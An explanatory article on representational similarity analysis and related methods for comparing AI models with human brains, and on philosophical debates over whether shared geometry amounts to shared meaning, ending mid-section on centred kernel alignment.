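# Whether shared representation geometry between AI and human brains indicates shared meaning

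## What representation geometry is and how two systems are compared

Representation geometry is the pattern of distances among the internal states that a system produces for a set of inputs. The system can be a brain or an artificial neural network, and the inputs can be words, sentences, pictures or sounds. In both systems, the state for "dog" is usually closer to the state for "wolf" than to the state for "car". Neuroscientists and AI researchers have measured how similar these patterns are across AI models and between models and people, and they often find more similarity than expected by chance.

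Researchers dispute what the agreement shows. One view is that a model and a person who arrange words similarly mean much the same things by them. Another is that the similarity comes from shared text, shared categories or the way researchers score it, and that meaning requires something further, such as contact with the things the words stand for. Much of the dispute depends on what the researchers compared, so the methods come first.

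### From an input to a vector

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. When the network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. The list of activations in one layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, this list has 768 numbers. Researchers call the list an embedding when they treat it as a vector, or a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

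Words usually appear with other words, so researchers have to decide which numbers to use as a word's representation. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, gave their models whole sentences from stories that people had followed in a brain scanner. They took the vectors at each word's position, averaged them if the model had split the word into pieces, and averaged again over all the sentences that contained the word to get one vector per word.

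Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For a picture shown alone, researchers usually fit a linear model to each voxel's signal and keep one number, the size of that voxel's response to the picture. Running text is harder because fMRI has poor time resolution. Li and colleagues averaged the scans in a window around each word using Gaussian smoothing, which weights them by a bell-shaped curve. With electrodes, which have much finer timing, researchers can count each neuron's spikes in a window after the stimulus. The responses across voxels, neurons or recording sites again form one vector per input.

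Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the dominant procedure, which first estimates activity patterns by regression and then compares them, introduces spurious structure into the similarities, particularly with fMRI data. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) also point out in *Representational geometry* that an fMRI or electrode study typically has no more than a few hundred channels for a brain region, so it gives only a lower bound on the information there.

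Suppose a network has 768 numbers for "dog" and a region of someone's cortex has 300. The two lists cannot be compared number by number. Even if they were the same length, the network's twelfth unit would have no reason to correspond to the twelfth voxel. The same problem arises between two people's brains, because the voxels of one person's visual cortex do not match those of another's one to one. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) identified this correspondence problem as an obstacle to testing network models against brain data. The paper proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns within each system instead of the patterns themselves.

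### The dissimilarity matrix and RSA

The idea had been in psychology for decades. Op de Beeck (2019), in *Characterizing information processing in human (and animal) brains*, traces it to Roger Shepard, who published *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations*, a study of the shapes of American states, with Susan Chipman in 1970. Shepard and Chipman held that an internal representation need not resemble its object. The representation of a square does not have to be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They looked for a parallel between the relations among objects and the relations among representations, which is why they called it second-order.

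Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini turned this into a general procedure, representational similarity analysis (RSA). Let x₁, …, xₙ be one system's vectors for n inputs and y₁, …, yₙ the other system's vectors for the same inputs in the same order. Each system gets a dissimilarity matrix, the table of distances between every pair of inputs:

D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖  and  E(i, j) = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

Both tables have n rows and n columns, however many units or voxels went into them, so they can stand side by side where the raw vectors could not. They are symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 distances to compare. For a set of 92 images that comes to 4,186. RSA correlates them:

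r = Σ (D(i, j) − D̄)(E(i, j) − Ē) / √[ Σ (D(i, j) − D̄)² · Σ (E(i, j) − Ē)² ]

The sums run over all pairs with i < j, and D̄ and Ē are the mean distances. A value of 1 means that the distances in one system rise and fall in exact proportion with those in the other. Researchers may replace the straight-line distance with another measure. A popular one is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns and ignores how strongly a region responds overall.

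RSA does not require matching units to voxels, but both systems must receive the same inputs, and the experimenter must know which response goes with which input.

### Four words in a plane

A small example shows what the correlation detects. Dog is at (0, 0), wolf at (0, 1), car at (3, 0) and truck at (3, 1). The animals are on the left and the vehicles on the right, with dog level with car and wolf level with truck. The table gives the six pairwise distances for this arrangement and three altered versions of it.

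| Pair | Original | Rotated | Car and truck exchanged | Horizontal coordinate cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| car–truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 3 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.30 |
| wolf–truck | 3 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.30 |
| dog–truck | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3 | 1.04 |
| wolf–car | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3 | 1.04 |
| RSA correlation with the original | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.39 |

Rotating the four points changes their coordinates. A quarter turn, for example, moves truck from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The six distances between the points do not change, so the correlation stays at 1. This is desirable because the axes of a network or a brain scan are arbitrary and depend on the equipment.

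Exchanging car and truck, by contrast, reverses which vehicle each animal is nearer to. Dog was nearer to car and is now nearer to truck, while wolf was nearer to truck and is now nearer to car. Yet the correlation is still about 0.99. Distances between animals and vehicles are 3 or more, while distances within each category are 1, and this gap is so large that the difference between 3 and 3.16 barely affects the correlation.

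The 0.99 is Pearson's correlation coefficient, calculated with the formula above. Spearman's rank correlation for the exchanged arrangement is only 0.5, because in a ranking the step from 3 to 3.16 counts as much as the step from 1 to 3. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), Nili, Wingfield and colleagues recommend rank correlation over Pearson's in most cases, because distances in an fMRI signal may not grow in proportion to distances in a model.

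Using ranks does not always solve this problem, though. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data for 92 images from a known geometry and scored several candidate models against the data. Two crude models that contained only category divisions scored significantly higher than the true geometry under Spearman's coefficient. The true geometry scored highest under Kendall's τ_A, a rank measure that handles ties differently. A high RSA score may therefore reflect a few broad categories and very little of the arrangement within them.

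Four items are also far too few to rule out chance. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the four points, and eight of them keep the animals together and the vehicles together, so a third of all random relabellings would score 0.99 or better. Researchers run the same check on real data by shuffling one system's labels many times and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the observed one. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) consider any similarity score uninterpretable without such a baseline. On several common measures, unrelated representations score above zero on average, and this average rises as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs.

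Some measures ignore the lengths. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two systems have in common, so it depends only on which items are close to which. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accordingly warn in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that a rise in one similarity score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry.

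### Maps from one system to another

The other way to compare two systems is to fit a map between them. An encoding model predicts brain activity from a model's embeddings, usually one voxel at a time. A decoder predicts the stimulus or its embedding from brain activity. Researchers fit either kind of map on some inputs and test it on others. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper on mapping models in cognitive neuroscience, distinguishes the model of brain function, which supplies the features, from the mapping model, which relates those features to the recording. The distinction matters because a good prediction may depend heavily on the mapping.

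The most restricted map in common use is the orthogonal map, a rotation or reflection. Li and colleagues fitted one by Procrustes analysis, which finds the matrix R that minimises ‖RX − Z‖ subject to RᵀR = I, where X holds the fMRI vectors and Z the word embeddings. If the two spaces differ in dimension, they first compress the larger one. The constraint RᵀR = I prevents stretching, so R preserves every distance. Conversely, if two systems have the same dissimilarity matrix of straight-line distances, some rotation or reflection, together with a shift of the origin, lays one set of points exactly on the other.

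Ridge regression allows much more. It predicts each coordinate of the target as a weighted sum of all the coordinates of the source, choosing the weights θ that minimise ‖z − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖². The penalty λ limits the size of the weights, but when λ is small, the map can stretch some directions enormously and flatten others. In the last column of the table, the horizontal coordinate is cut to a tenth, so dog's nearest neighbour is car and the RSA correlation with the original is negative. A linear map can still restore the original perfectly by multiplying the horizontal coordinate by ten, even though the two arrangements group the words in opposite ways.

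Even a linear map cannot undo the swap of car and truck, because it would have to flip the vertical coordinate for vehicles but not for animals. A nonlinear map, such as a small neural network, can do this. With enough flexibility and data, a nonlinear map can turn almost any arrangement into almost any other, as long as different inputs start with different vectors.

Success with a freer map is weaker evidence of shared geometry, because some of the similarity comes from the fitting rather than from the systems themselves. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an fMRI experiment in which colours were decoded most accurately from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but the distances among responses matched the colour space of human perception only in V4, a later area. V1 contained the colour information in a different arrangement. They also point out that the retina already contains all the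 information about a visual stimulus that any later brain region has. A sufficiently free map from the retina could therefore, in principle, predict everything the visual cortex represents, but this would not show that the retina groups objects as the cortex does.

Linear projections can also overfit. Li and colleagues had about 950 data points to learn theirs from, while their largest model's vectors have 7,168 dimensions. When the source has more dimensions than the sample has words, an unpenalised linear map can usually fit the training words perfectly, whatever the target is. Testing on held-out words is therefore essential, but it may not be enough, since Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that high-dimensional regressions can inflate alignment scores and fail to identify the models that are truly brain-like.

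Regression is still useful. Kriegeskorte and Kievit count a property as explicitly represented when a weighted sum of responses can extract it, since other neurons could then read it out directly. A linear decoder is the right tool for testing whether a region contains information in that form.

### Retrieval scores and the noise ceiling

Once a map is in place, the usual test is retrieval. The researcher maps an input's vector from one system into the other system's space and ranks all the candidates there by closeness to the mapped vector. Mean rank is the average rank of the correct match over all the inputs, and top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs whose correct match ranks first. With n candidates, guessing gives a mean rank of (n + 1)/2 and a top-1 accuracy of 1/n.

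Retrieval can reveal differences that RSA misses. In the exchanged arrangement, the best orthogonal map gets either the animals or the vehicles right and swaps the other two. Top-1 accuracy is 50 per cent and the mean rank is 1.5, which is better than the 25 per cent and 2.5 for guessing but far from the near-perfect retrieval one would expect from an RSA score of 0.99.

Finding the right word is harder when there are more candidates. One of the two datasets that Li and colleagues used, from readers of a *Harry Potter* text, has 1,291 different words, so guessing is right 0.08 per cent of the time. The other has 381, so guessing is right about three times as often. They also report how often the right word is among the nearest 5, 10 or 30 candidates, because a word's closest neighbours tend to be its own inflected forms or its synonyms. This is sensible, but it makes success easier, so a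 top-10 figure should not be treated as a top-1 figure.

A person's brain responses to the same word vary from one occasion to the next, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the score that the true model would be expected to reach given this noise. Because the true model is unknown, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the ceiling. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's dissimilarity matrix with the average over all participants. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes the participant's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that participant out of the average, which underestimates the ceiling because the remaining data are limited.

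A correlation of 0.2 is poor if the ceiling is 0.6, but about as good as the data permit if the ceiling is 0.22. Even in the second case, the model's geometry may differ from the brain's, because such noisy measurements could hide large differences. Nili and colleagues recommend improving the experiment in that situation.

### Prediction, geometry and meaning

Writers on this subject readily shift between three claims that require different evidence. The weakest is that one system predicts another, meaning that a fitted map can convert one system's representations into the other's on inputs not used to fit it. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation in a brain region a very low bar for a model, because many quite different models will do so.

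A stronger claim is that the two systems share a geometry. This requires the distances to agree, or an orthogonal map to be enough to match the systems, and the agreement must hold within broad categories as well as between them. If the systems share a geometry, a rotation is enough to predict one from the other. But successful prediction does not imply shared geometry, as the shrunken arrangement and the colour experiment both show.

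The claim that the systems share meaning concerns content, that is, what their representations are about, and a distance matrix alone cannot settle it. Swapping both dog with wolf and car with truck leaves all six distances unchanged. Two systems could therefore have an RSA correlation of exactly 1 even if one responded to dogs as the other responds to wolves, and to cars as the other responds to trucks. Whether their matching states would mean the same thing depends on whether a representation gets its content from the things it picks out in the world or from its role in a system's inferences and actions.

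## Whether the same geometry can amount to the same meaning

If a concept's meaning is its position among other concepts, two systems with the same geometry mean the same things, and RSA comes close to measuring how much meaning they share. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a view like this from the late 1980s, drawing on the small neural networks of the time. His critics Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore named it state-space semantics, because it locates concepts in the space of a network's possible activation states.

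### Concepts as positions in a space

Churchland liked to explain the idea with faces. Each face is a point in a space, and one dimension of the space might be the width of the nose. His simplified face space had three dimensions, but he thought the human version probably had at least twenty. Faces with nearby points look alike. On his view, concepts in general work the same way, so DOG lies close to WOLF and far from CAR, and its position relative to other concepts makes it the concept of a dog. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credited the view with explaining why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster after seeing a related one.

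The difficulty comes with comparing two people. In their book *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Lepore asked when one person's space counts as the same as another's. A position is a list of values on some dimensions, so two people's concepts have similar positions only if the dimensions mean the same thing. A high value for nose width is not similar to a high value for body weight. Churchland therefore has to assume that people share the meanings of the dimensions to explain how they share the meanings of their concepts.

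Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also ask where the dimensions get their content. It cannot come from the concepts that the dimensions locate, because that would be circular. It could come from a position in some further space, but then the dimensions of that space need content too. Churchland's answer, as they read him, was causal. The redness dimension is about redness because red things affect it. Fodor and Lepore accept this, but ask why only dimensions should get their content this way. If a causal link to red things can make a state represent red, a causal link to dogs can make a state represent dogs, and the concept's position is not needed to explain what it represents.

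People also know different things. Someone who has never heard of Guadalajara, for example, cannot place Nebraska by its distance from there. Fodor and Lepore point out that the geometry provides no rule for how much two people's knowledge can differ while they still share a concept of Nebraska. They called this the collateral information problem, and *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* connects it to how little different people's histories may have in common.

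### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell answer the objection by comparing distances between points instead of dimensions. On their proposal, points in two spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. They measure this by correlating the distances in one space with those in the other, so nobody has to know what any unit stands for. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini brought the same measure to neuroscience ten years later as RSA.

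Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a series of spectrophotometer readings of light intensity at different wavelengths. They prepared the samples in four formats, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. The "real" format consisted of 12 intensities scaled between 0 and 1. The "binary" format represented each intensity as eight binary digits, and the "gaussian" format spread it over five units. The "sequential" format gave only the sample's serial number in the file, one digit per unit. The file listed the reds first, then the yellows and so on, so the serial number still carried some information about colour.

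For each format, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. Each network had three hidden units, the units between input and output. A second experiment used the real format, now with all 61 readings, and a variant of the sequential format. Its networks had between one and ten hidden units and were trained for less time. Those with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

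| Comparison | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Inputs, real and gaussian | nearly 1 |
| Inputs, binary with real or gaussian | about 0.6 |
| Inputs, sequential with the others | almost none |
| Hidden units, same format, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Hidden units, across real, binary and gaussian | above 0.8 |
| Hidden units, sequential with the others | somewhat lower |
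| Second experiment, same format, three to ten hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Second experiment, real with sequential | about 0.3 |

The number of hidden units made little difference, which supports Laakso and Cottrell against the demand for shared dimensions. The real, binary and gaussian inputs already resembled one another before any learning, so the high correlations across these formats are less impressive than they look. The real and sequential inputs had the least in common, which makes comparing them the hardest test, and in the second experiment that correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mostly to the shorter training, and they may be right, but these networks had learned the colour task. Two networks can evidently classify the same samples as red and green while placing the reds at different distances from the greens. All the networks also learned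 from the same five labels, which may account for much of the similarity that did appear.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, later extended the same method to a broader range of networks, with mixed results. His colour networks developed consistent arrangements of colours that matched human judgements. In his face-recognition networks, however, the relations among faces could vary from one network to another, and were sometimes artificial rather than based on the similarities people see. This may be because a network can learn the order of colours from the light, whereas naming faces lets it arrange the names in many ways.

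Fodor and Lepore thought the experiment answered the wrong question. Each axis of these networks' activation spaces is the activation of a hidden unit, while an axis of Churchland's semantic space is a property such as the width of a nose. Comparing activation patterns across networks of different sizes might show when two brains are in similar states. Showing that similar brain states have similar contents would require a further argument, and they found none in Churchland.

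They illustrate this with two people's concepts of a rock. One person has only the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. The other has the same three dimensions, with the same values for rocks, plus a dimension for animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Matching the three shared dimensions would make the two concepts identical, which seems wrong. This is an objection to Churchland's suggestion that the smaller space could be embedded in the larger one. It is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, because the belief about animacy would change the distances between ROCK and other concepts, such as TURTLE, and therefore change the correlation. However, their measure has no threshold for how similar two concepts must be to count as shared.

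Fodor and Lepore doubt that any degree of similarity would amount to sameness of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but it would not make "Nixon is dead" true. Likewise, someone who wants a diamond will not settle for an imitation, however good. Things are always similar in some particular respect, and a correlation coefficient does not show which respects matter to the person. This is a serious objection to replacing all of semantics with geometry, but geometry could still measure one ingredient of meaning or give evidence of it.

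### Four words without labels

Laakso and Cottrell mention briefly that each point is labeled with the stimulus that produced it. RSA needs these labels, and they come from the experimenter, who knows that both networks received the same red sample. So the correspondence between the two spaces already depends on a causal connection to the same object, which is what Fodor and Lepore said Churchland would need.

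The earlier four-word example shows how much the labels contribute. Swapping the two animals with each other and the two vehicles with each other left every distance in the rectangle unchanged. Swapping dog with car and wolf with truck also leaves every distance unchanged, although it puts each vehicle where an animal was. Someone who had only the two tables of distances could not tell which pair was the animals. Of the 24 ways to match one system's words with the other's, four fit the distances perfectly, and three of those four pair every word with the wrong one.

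Adding a fifth word, horse, at (1, 0) removes the ambiguity. Horse is nearer to dog than to wolf and nearer to car than to truck, so every word now has its own set of distances to the rest, and only one of the 120 possible matchings preserves all ten distances. Wrong matchings can still come close. Swapping dog with wolf and car with truck gives an RSA correlation of 0.97, which would be hard to tell from a perfect match with noisy measurements. Swapping dog with car and wolf with truck gives only 0.79, so confusing animals with vehicles is now easier to detect.

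Psychologists have asked whether concepts in larger sets can be identified in this way by their relations to one another. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, imagine two people, Joan and John, who both have a concept of mushrooms, although John believes that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows about spores. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, is designed to match Joan's concepts with John's using only the similarities within each person's system. It starts with every possible pairing as a weak candidate. Two pairings strengthen each other when the distance between the two concepts in Joan's system is close to the distance between their partners in John's. Pairings that give one concept two different partners weaken each other. After many rounds, a consistent set of matches usually emerges.

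This procedure would make no progress on the rectangle of four words. Every word has the same three distances to the others, so all 16 pairings receive the same support in every round. In Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations, the concepts were points at random positions, and the second system was a noisy copy of the first. The algorithm tolerated moderate noise. Although a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more concepts, the algorithm's accuracy tended to rise with their number, because each match had to satisfy more distances.

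They do not conclude that meaning consists only of internal relations. Combining those relations with some outside information about which concepts correspond produced better results than either did alone, and Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky (2005) built on this combination in *Connecting concepts to the world and each other*.

A random scatter of points has few symmetries, but real concepts might have more. Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested this in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2020) with embeddings built from text, images and audio. They matched the concepts in one system to those in another in many ways, most of them wrong to some degree, and measured how well the similarities between concepts correlated under each matching. Matchings with more correct pairs generally had higher correlations, and this pattern became clearer with more concepts and more systems.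 Concepts that children learn early aligned especially well. A learner would still need an efficient way to search for the right matching, because even 20 concepts allow more than two quintillion matchings.

### From a match to a reference

If the search succeeds and exactly one matching fits, we know which of your concepts corresponds to which of mine, but not yet what those concepts are about.

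An old argument against structuralism in the philosophy of science explains why. Bertrand Russell claimed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the external world only by its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because one can define relations among the members of any large enough collection that give it any structure. If we know only that the world has a certain structure, we therefore know little more than how many things are in it.

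Five coins can have the same geometry as the five words if the "distance" between two coins is defined as the distance between the corresponding words. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, makes the same point about maps. Under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already correspond in structure to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. The colonial Survey of India was still a great achievement, because it produced a map on which ordinary spatial distance corresponds to distance on the ground.

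So the relation between things in the world has to be a genuine one, such as how alike two animals actually are. David Lewis defended a restriction of this kind in 1984. He argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones where they can. This restriction excludes the coins. It also makes a match between a network's distances and independently measured similarities among objects a real finding, whatever Newman's argument shows about structure in the abstract. But which relations are natural is a fact about the world, and we can't learn it from the distances inside a system.

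Lewis was responding to an argument by Hilary Putnam, who gave a detailed version of it in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). If we assume for simplicity that there are as many dogs as cars, a rule could swap each dog with a different car and leave everything else alone. We could then reinterpret the language so that "dog" refers to cars and "barks" applies to whatever the rule swaps with a thing that barks. "Dogs bark" would still be true, and if we adjusted every other word in the same way, so would every other sentence that was true before. Complete agreement about which sentences are true therefore does not determine what the words refer to, and agreement about distances gives us less information than that.

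The natural reply is that dogs, not cars, cause us to use the word "dog". Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that the swap can reinterpret "cause" too. Many philosophers find this unconvincing, and they seem to be right, because the reply relies on the causal relation itself, not on how we describe it. But that relation holds between a system and its surroundings, so comparing two internal geometries cannot establish it.

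### What else could fix content

Goldstone and Rogosky call the causal answer external grounding. They quote a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so every definition leads to more unknown symbols. Putnam's Twin Earth story gives a further reason to look outside the head. On a planet otherwise exactly like ours, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When an earthling and her duplicate there think that water is wet, they have the same internal states, and so would have the same representation geometry, yet Putnam held that they are thinking about different substances.

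A causal theory also allows two thinkers to share a meaning when their geometries differ. A child and a vet probably arrange their concepts of animals very differently, but both can think about dogs because both have interacted with them. The theory has to explain error, though. If a fox at dusk causes someone to think "dog", a causal theorist has to explain why the thought is false and not a true thought about dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk. Many causal theorists answer by using the state's history to determine which of its causes gave it a function.

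Conceptual role theories stay closer to Churchland. According to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, "mutton" has the meaning it does because English also has "sheep" for the living animal and "pork" for the meat of another one. Similarly, someone who lacks the concepts of batter, ball and swing cannot have baseball's concept of a strike. These theories make a concept's meaning depend on its role among other concepts, but a table of distances records very little of that role. Distance is symmetric, whereas we can infer that something is an animal because it is a dog, but not that it is a dog because it is an animal. A distance also doesn't show how two concepts are related. Embeddings from text often place "hot" near "cold" because the two words occur in similar sentences, although we draw different conclusions from them and act on them differently. For a conceptual role theorist, shared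 geometry is therefore at best indirect evidence of shared meaning, and tests of what a system infers and does are more direct.

Shea gives structure a larger part, on the condition that the system uses it. He defines a structural correspondence as a function f from internal states to things in the world that carries a relation V among the states to a relation H among the things:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

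As the pebbles show, such correspondences are easy to find. Shea calls one exploitable only if later processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V, and if both H and the things it relates matter to the system's tasks. An exploitable correspondence helps to fix content when it also explains how the system manages to perform those tasks, without relying on some further correspondence for the explanation.

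His main example is the rat's hippocampus, where place cells become active at particular locations and cells for neighbouring locations come to activate each other. The rat's brain uses these links to work out the shortest route to food. Co-activation corresponds to closeness in space, later processing is sensitive to co-activation, and the correspondence explains how the rat reaches food.

Vervet monkeys, by contrast, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes but make no use of relations among the calls. One could define a relation that mirrors how high off the ground each predator is usually found, but the monkeys respond to each call separately, so the calls represent predators, not height. Shea applies the same standard to neural similarity spaces. Brain activity may mirror the similarities among objects without the brain computing with those similarities. The brain plausibly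 does compute with them when people have to judge how alike two objects are, since the peculiarities of a person's judgements follow those of their neural responses.

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) argue in *Meaning from matching* that a system has representations with content only if it can also detect when they are wrong, such as by checking one source of information against another. A frog that snaps at a dummy and never registers the mistake may not represent flies. They value RSA for revealing that neural responses fall into nested categories such as animate and inanimate, which they take as evidence that the brain's code depends on similarity. But they call it an incomplete account of representation. RSA works with voxels or electrodes, which are not the units that brain regions read from one another, and it reveals little about whether anything downstream uses the geometry or corrects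 errors in it.

On either account, correlating two dissimilarity matrices is only a first step. A researcher would also have to alter the distances in one system, while changing as little else as possible, and test whether its performance changes as the correspondence predicts.

### The dispute over language models

A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the position of Harnad's dictionary reader. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that such a model cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and communicative intent, the purpose for which someone uses the words, and text contains only the form. In their best-known thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. It can manage small talk, but when an islander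 facing an angry bear asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never encountered the things the words stand for.

Current language models answer questions of that kind well, so the story's prediction now looks wrong. But the argument depends on whether we accept a definition of meaning that requires communicative intent, not on that prediction. Under that definition, a model could give excellent advice about bears, and have a geometry exactly like a person's, without meaning anything by it.

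In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning depends on conceptual role, or how a system's internal states relate to one another. Reference can't fully account for meaning, they say, because many meaningful words refer to nothing, and two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. They think language models probably learn many of these conceptual roles from text. On their view, evidence that a model's geometry resembles a person's supports the claim of shared meaning, although the argument needs the inferential relations as well as the distances. It also leaves reference aside, so it doesn't settle whether a model that uses the word "dog" is talking about actual dogs.

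In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), Anders Søgaard tries to recover reference from the geometry. He argues that language models' embeddings are similar enough in structure to representations of the world, such as those of image models, for a simple map to connect the two with few or no paired examples. The octopus could then work out which words go with which things. The absence of symmetries matters here, and the simulations by Goldstone and Rogosky and by Roads and Love make it plausible that structure considerably narrows the possible matches between words and things.

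Newman and Putnam show that Søgaard needs a further premise. Matching text with images yields a reference only if the images' representations already have one, presumably because light from dogs and cars produced them. A researcher may also find a match that the model doesn't use in its own processing. The researcher could then use the match to interpret the model, but Shea would not count it as fixing the content of anything inside the model.

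Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue instead that reference depends on the model's history. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of grounding, including links to the senses and links to the world, and treats links to the world as the kind that determines whether a model's states are about anything. On their account, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about it and has acquired the function of doing so. A text-only model has an indirect causal connection to dogs because people who have seen dogs wrote the text it was trained on. Training on human feedback, which rewards factual accuracy among other things, could then give some of the model's states the function of tracking facts about the world.

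Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model needs neither a camera nor a body to refer to things, and that having either would not be enough. Whether a particular model meets their conditions for reference depends on its training and internal workings, which have to be studied empirically. A high RSA correlation with a human brain could prompt such a study, but two systems with the same geometry could still have different histories and therefore different content.

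The table lists what would count as evidence of shared meaning on each of these views.

| View | What fixes content | Evidence that two systems share meaning | Is matching geometry enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space semantics (Churchland; Laakso and Cottrell) | Position among other representations | High correlation between distances, with the inputs labelled | Yes, to the degree that the distances agree |
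| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Part played in inference and action | The same inferences and uses across many situations | No, but it is partial evidence |
| Causal history (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Links to things in the world, and functions acquired through them | Matching states that track the same things and acquired the function of doing so | No |
| Exploited correspondence (Shea) | Structure that the system uses to perform its tasks | The same correspondence with the world, with changes to it affecting performance in both systems | No, unless both systems use it |
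| Representational mechanisms (Mamak and Miłkowski) | Structural similarity that guides action and that the system can check for error | Shared structure, plus detection of the same kinds of error | No |
| Communicative intent (Bender and Koller) | Relation between words and a speaker's purposes | The same words used with the same intentions | No |

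## Whether independently trained AI models share a geometry

Even if geometry is only partial evidence of shared meaning, how closely two systems' geometries agree still matters. Agreement is easiest to measure between AI models, because researchers can read every activation in a network without measurement noise and can give it millions of inputs, far more than they could present to a person in a brain scanner.

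### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that different networks represent data more and more alike as they grow, even when one learns from images and another from text. It proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. Under this hypothesis, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are like two shadows of the same animal, and a network that learned enough from either kind of data would represent the animal in much the same way.

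Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why independently trained models could develop a similar geometry. Few representations work well for many tasks, so training a network on more tasks leaves fewer suitable representations. A larger network is more likely to find one of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

It is less clear what the networks are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not a representation. This is a fair objection to the wording, but researchers can test whether models are becoming more alike without knowing what they would converge to.

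The main evidence across images and text comes from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. A vision model processes the pictures, a language model processes the captions, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how well they agree:

s = (1/n) Σ |Nₖ(i) ∩ Mₖ(i)| / k

Here Nₖ(i) is the set of the k pictures closest to picture i in the vision model, and Mₖ(i) is the set of the k captions closest to its caption in the language model. A picture and its caption count as the same item, so the overlap is the number of items in both sets. The sum runs over all n items. Huh and colleagues set k to 10. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 here.

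The score depends on the choice of k. For example, if car and truck swap places in a set containing only dog, wolf, car and truck, every word keeps the same nearest neighbour, so the score for k = 1 is 1. For k = 2 the score is 0.5, because each word's second neighbour changes, as when dog's becomes truck instead of car. For k = 3 the score is always 1, because each word's list contains all the other words.

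In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters. The score was 0.135, which means that a picture's ten neighbours and its caption's ten neighbours had an average of 1.35 items in common. That is about 14 times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the neighbours differ.

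Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision models, and they relied more on this trend than on the size of the agreement. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea to networks that predict how an environment will change, and reports evidence that these networks also converge, within limits set by their architecture.

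### Scores that rise with model size

More capable models are usually larger, and some similarity scores rise with size even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues attribute this increase to the width and number of the models' layers.

Width matters most for measures that use all the distances or similarities at once. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold the two models' vectors for the same inputs, with the mean subtracted, linear CKA is

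CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

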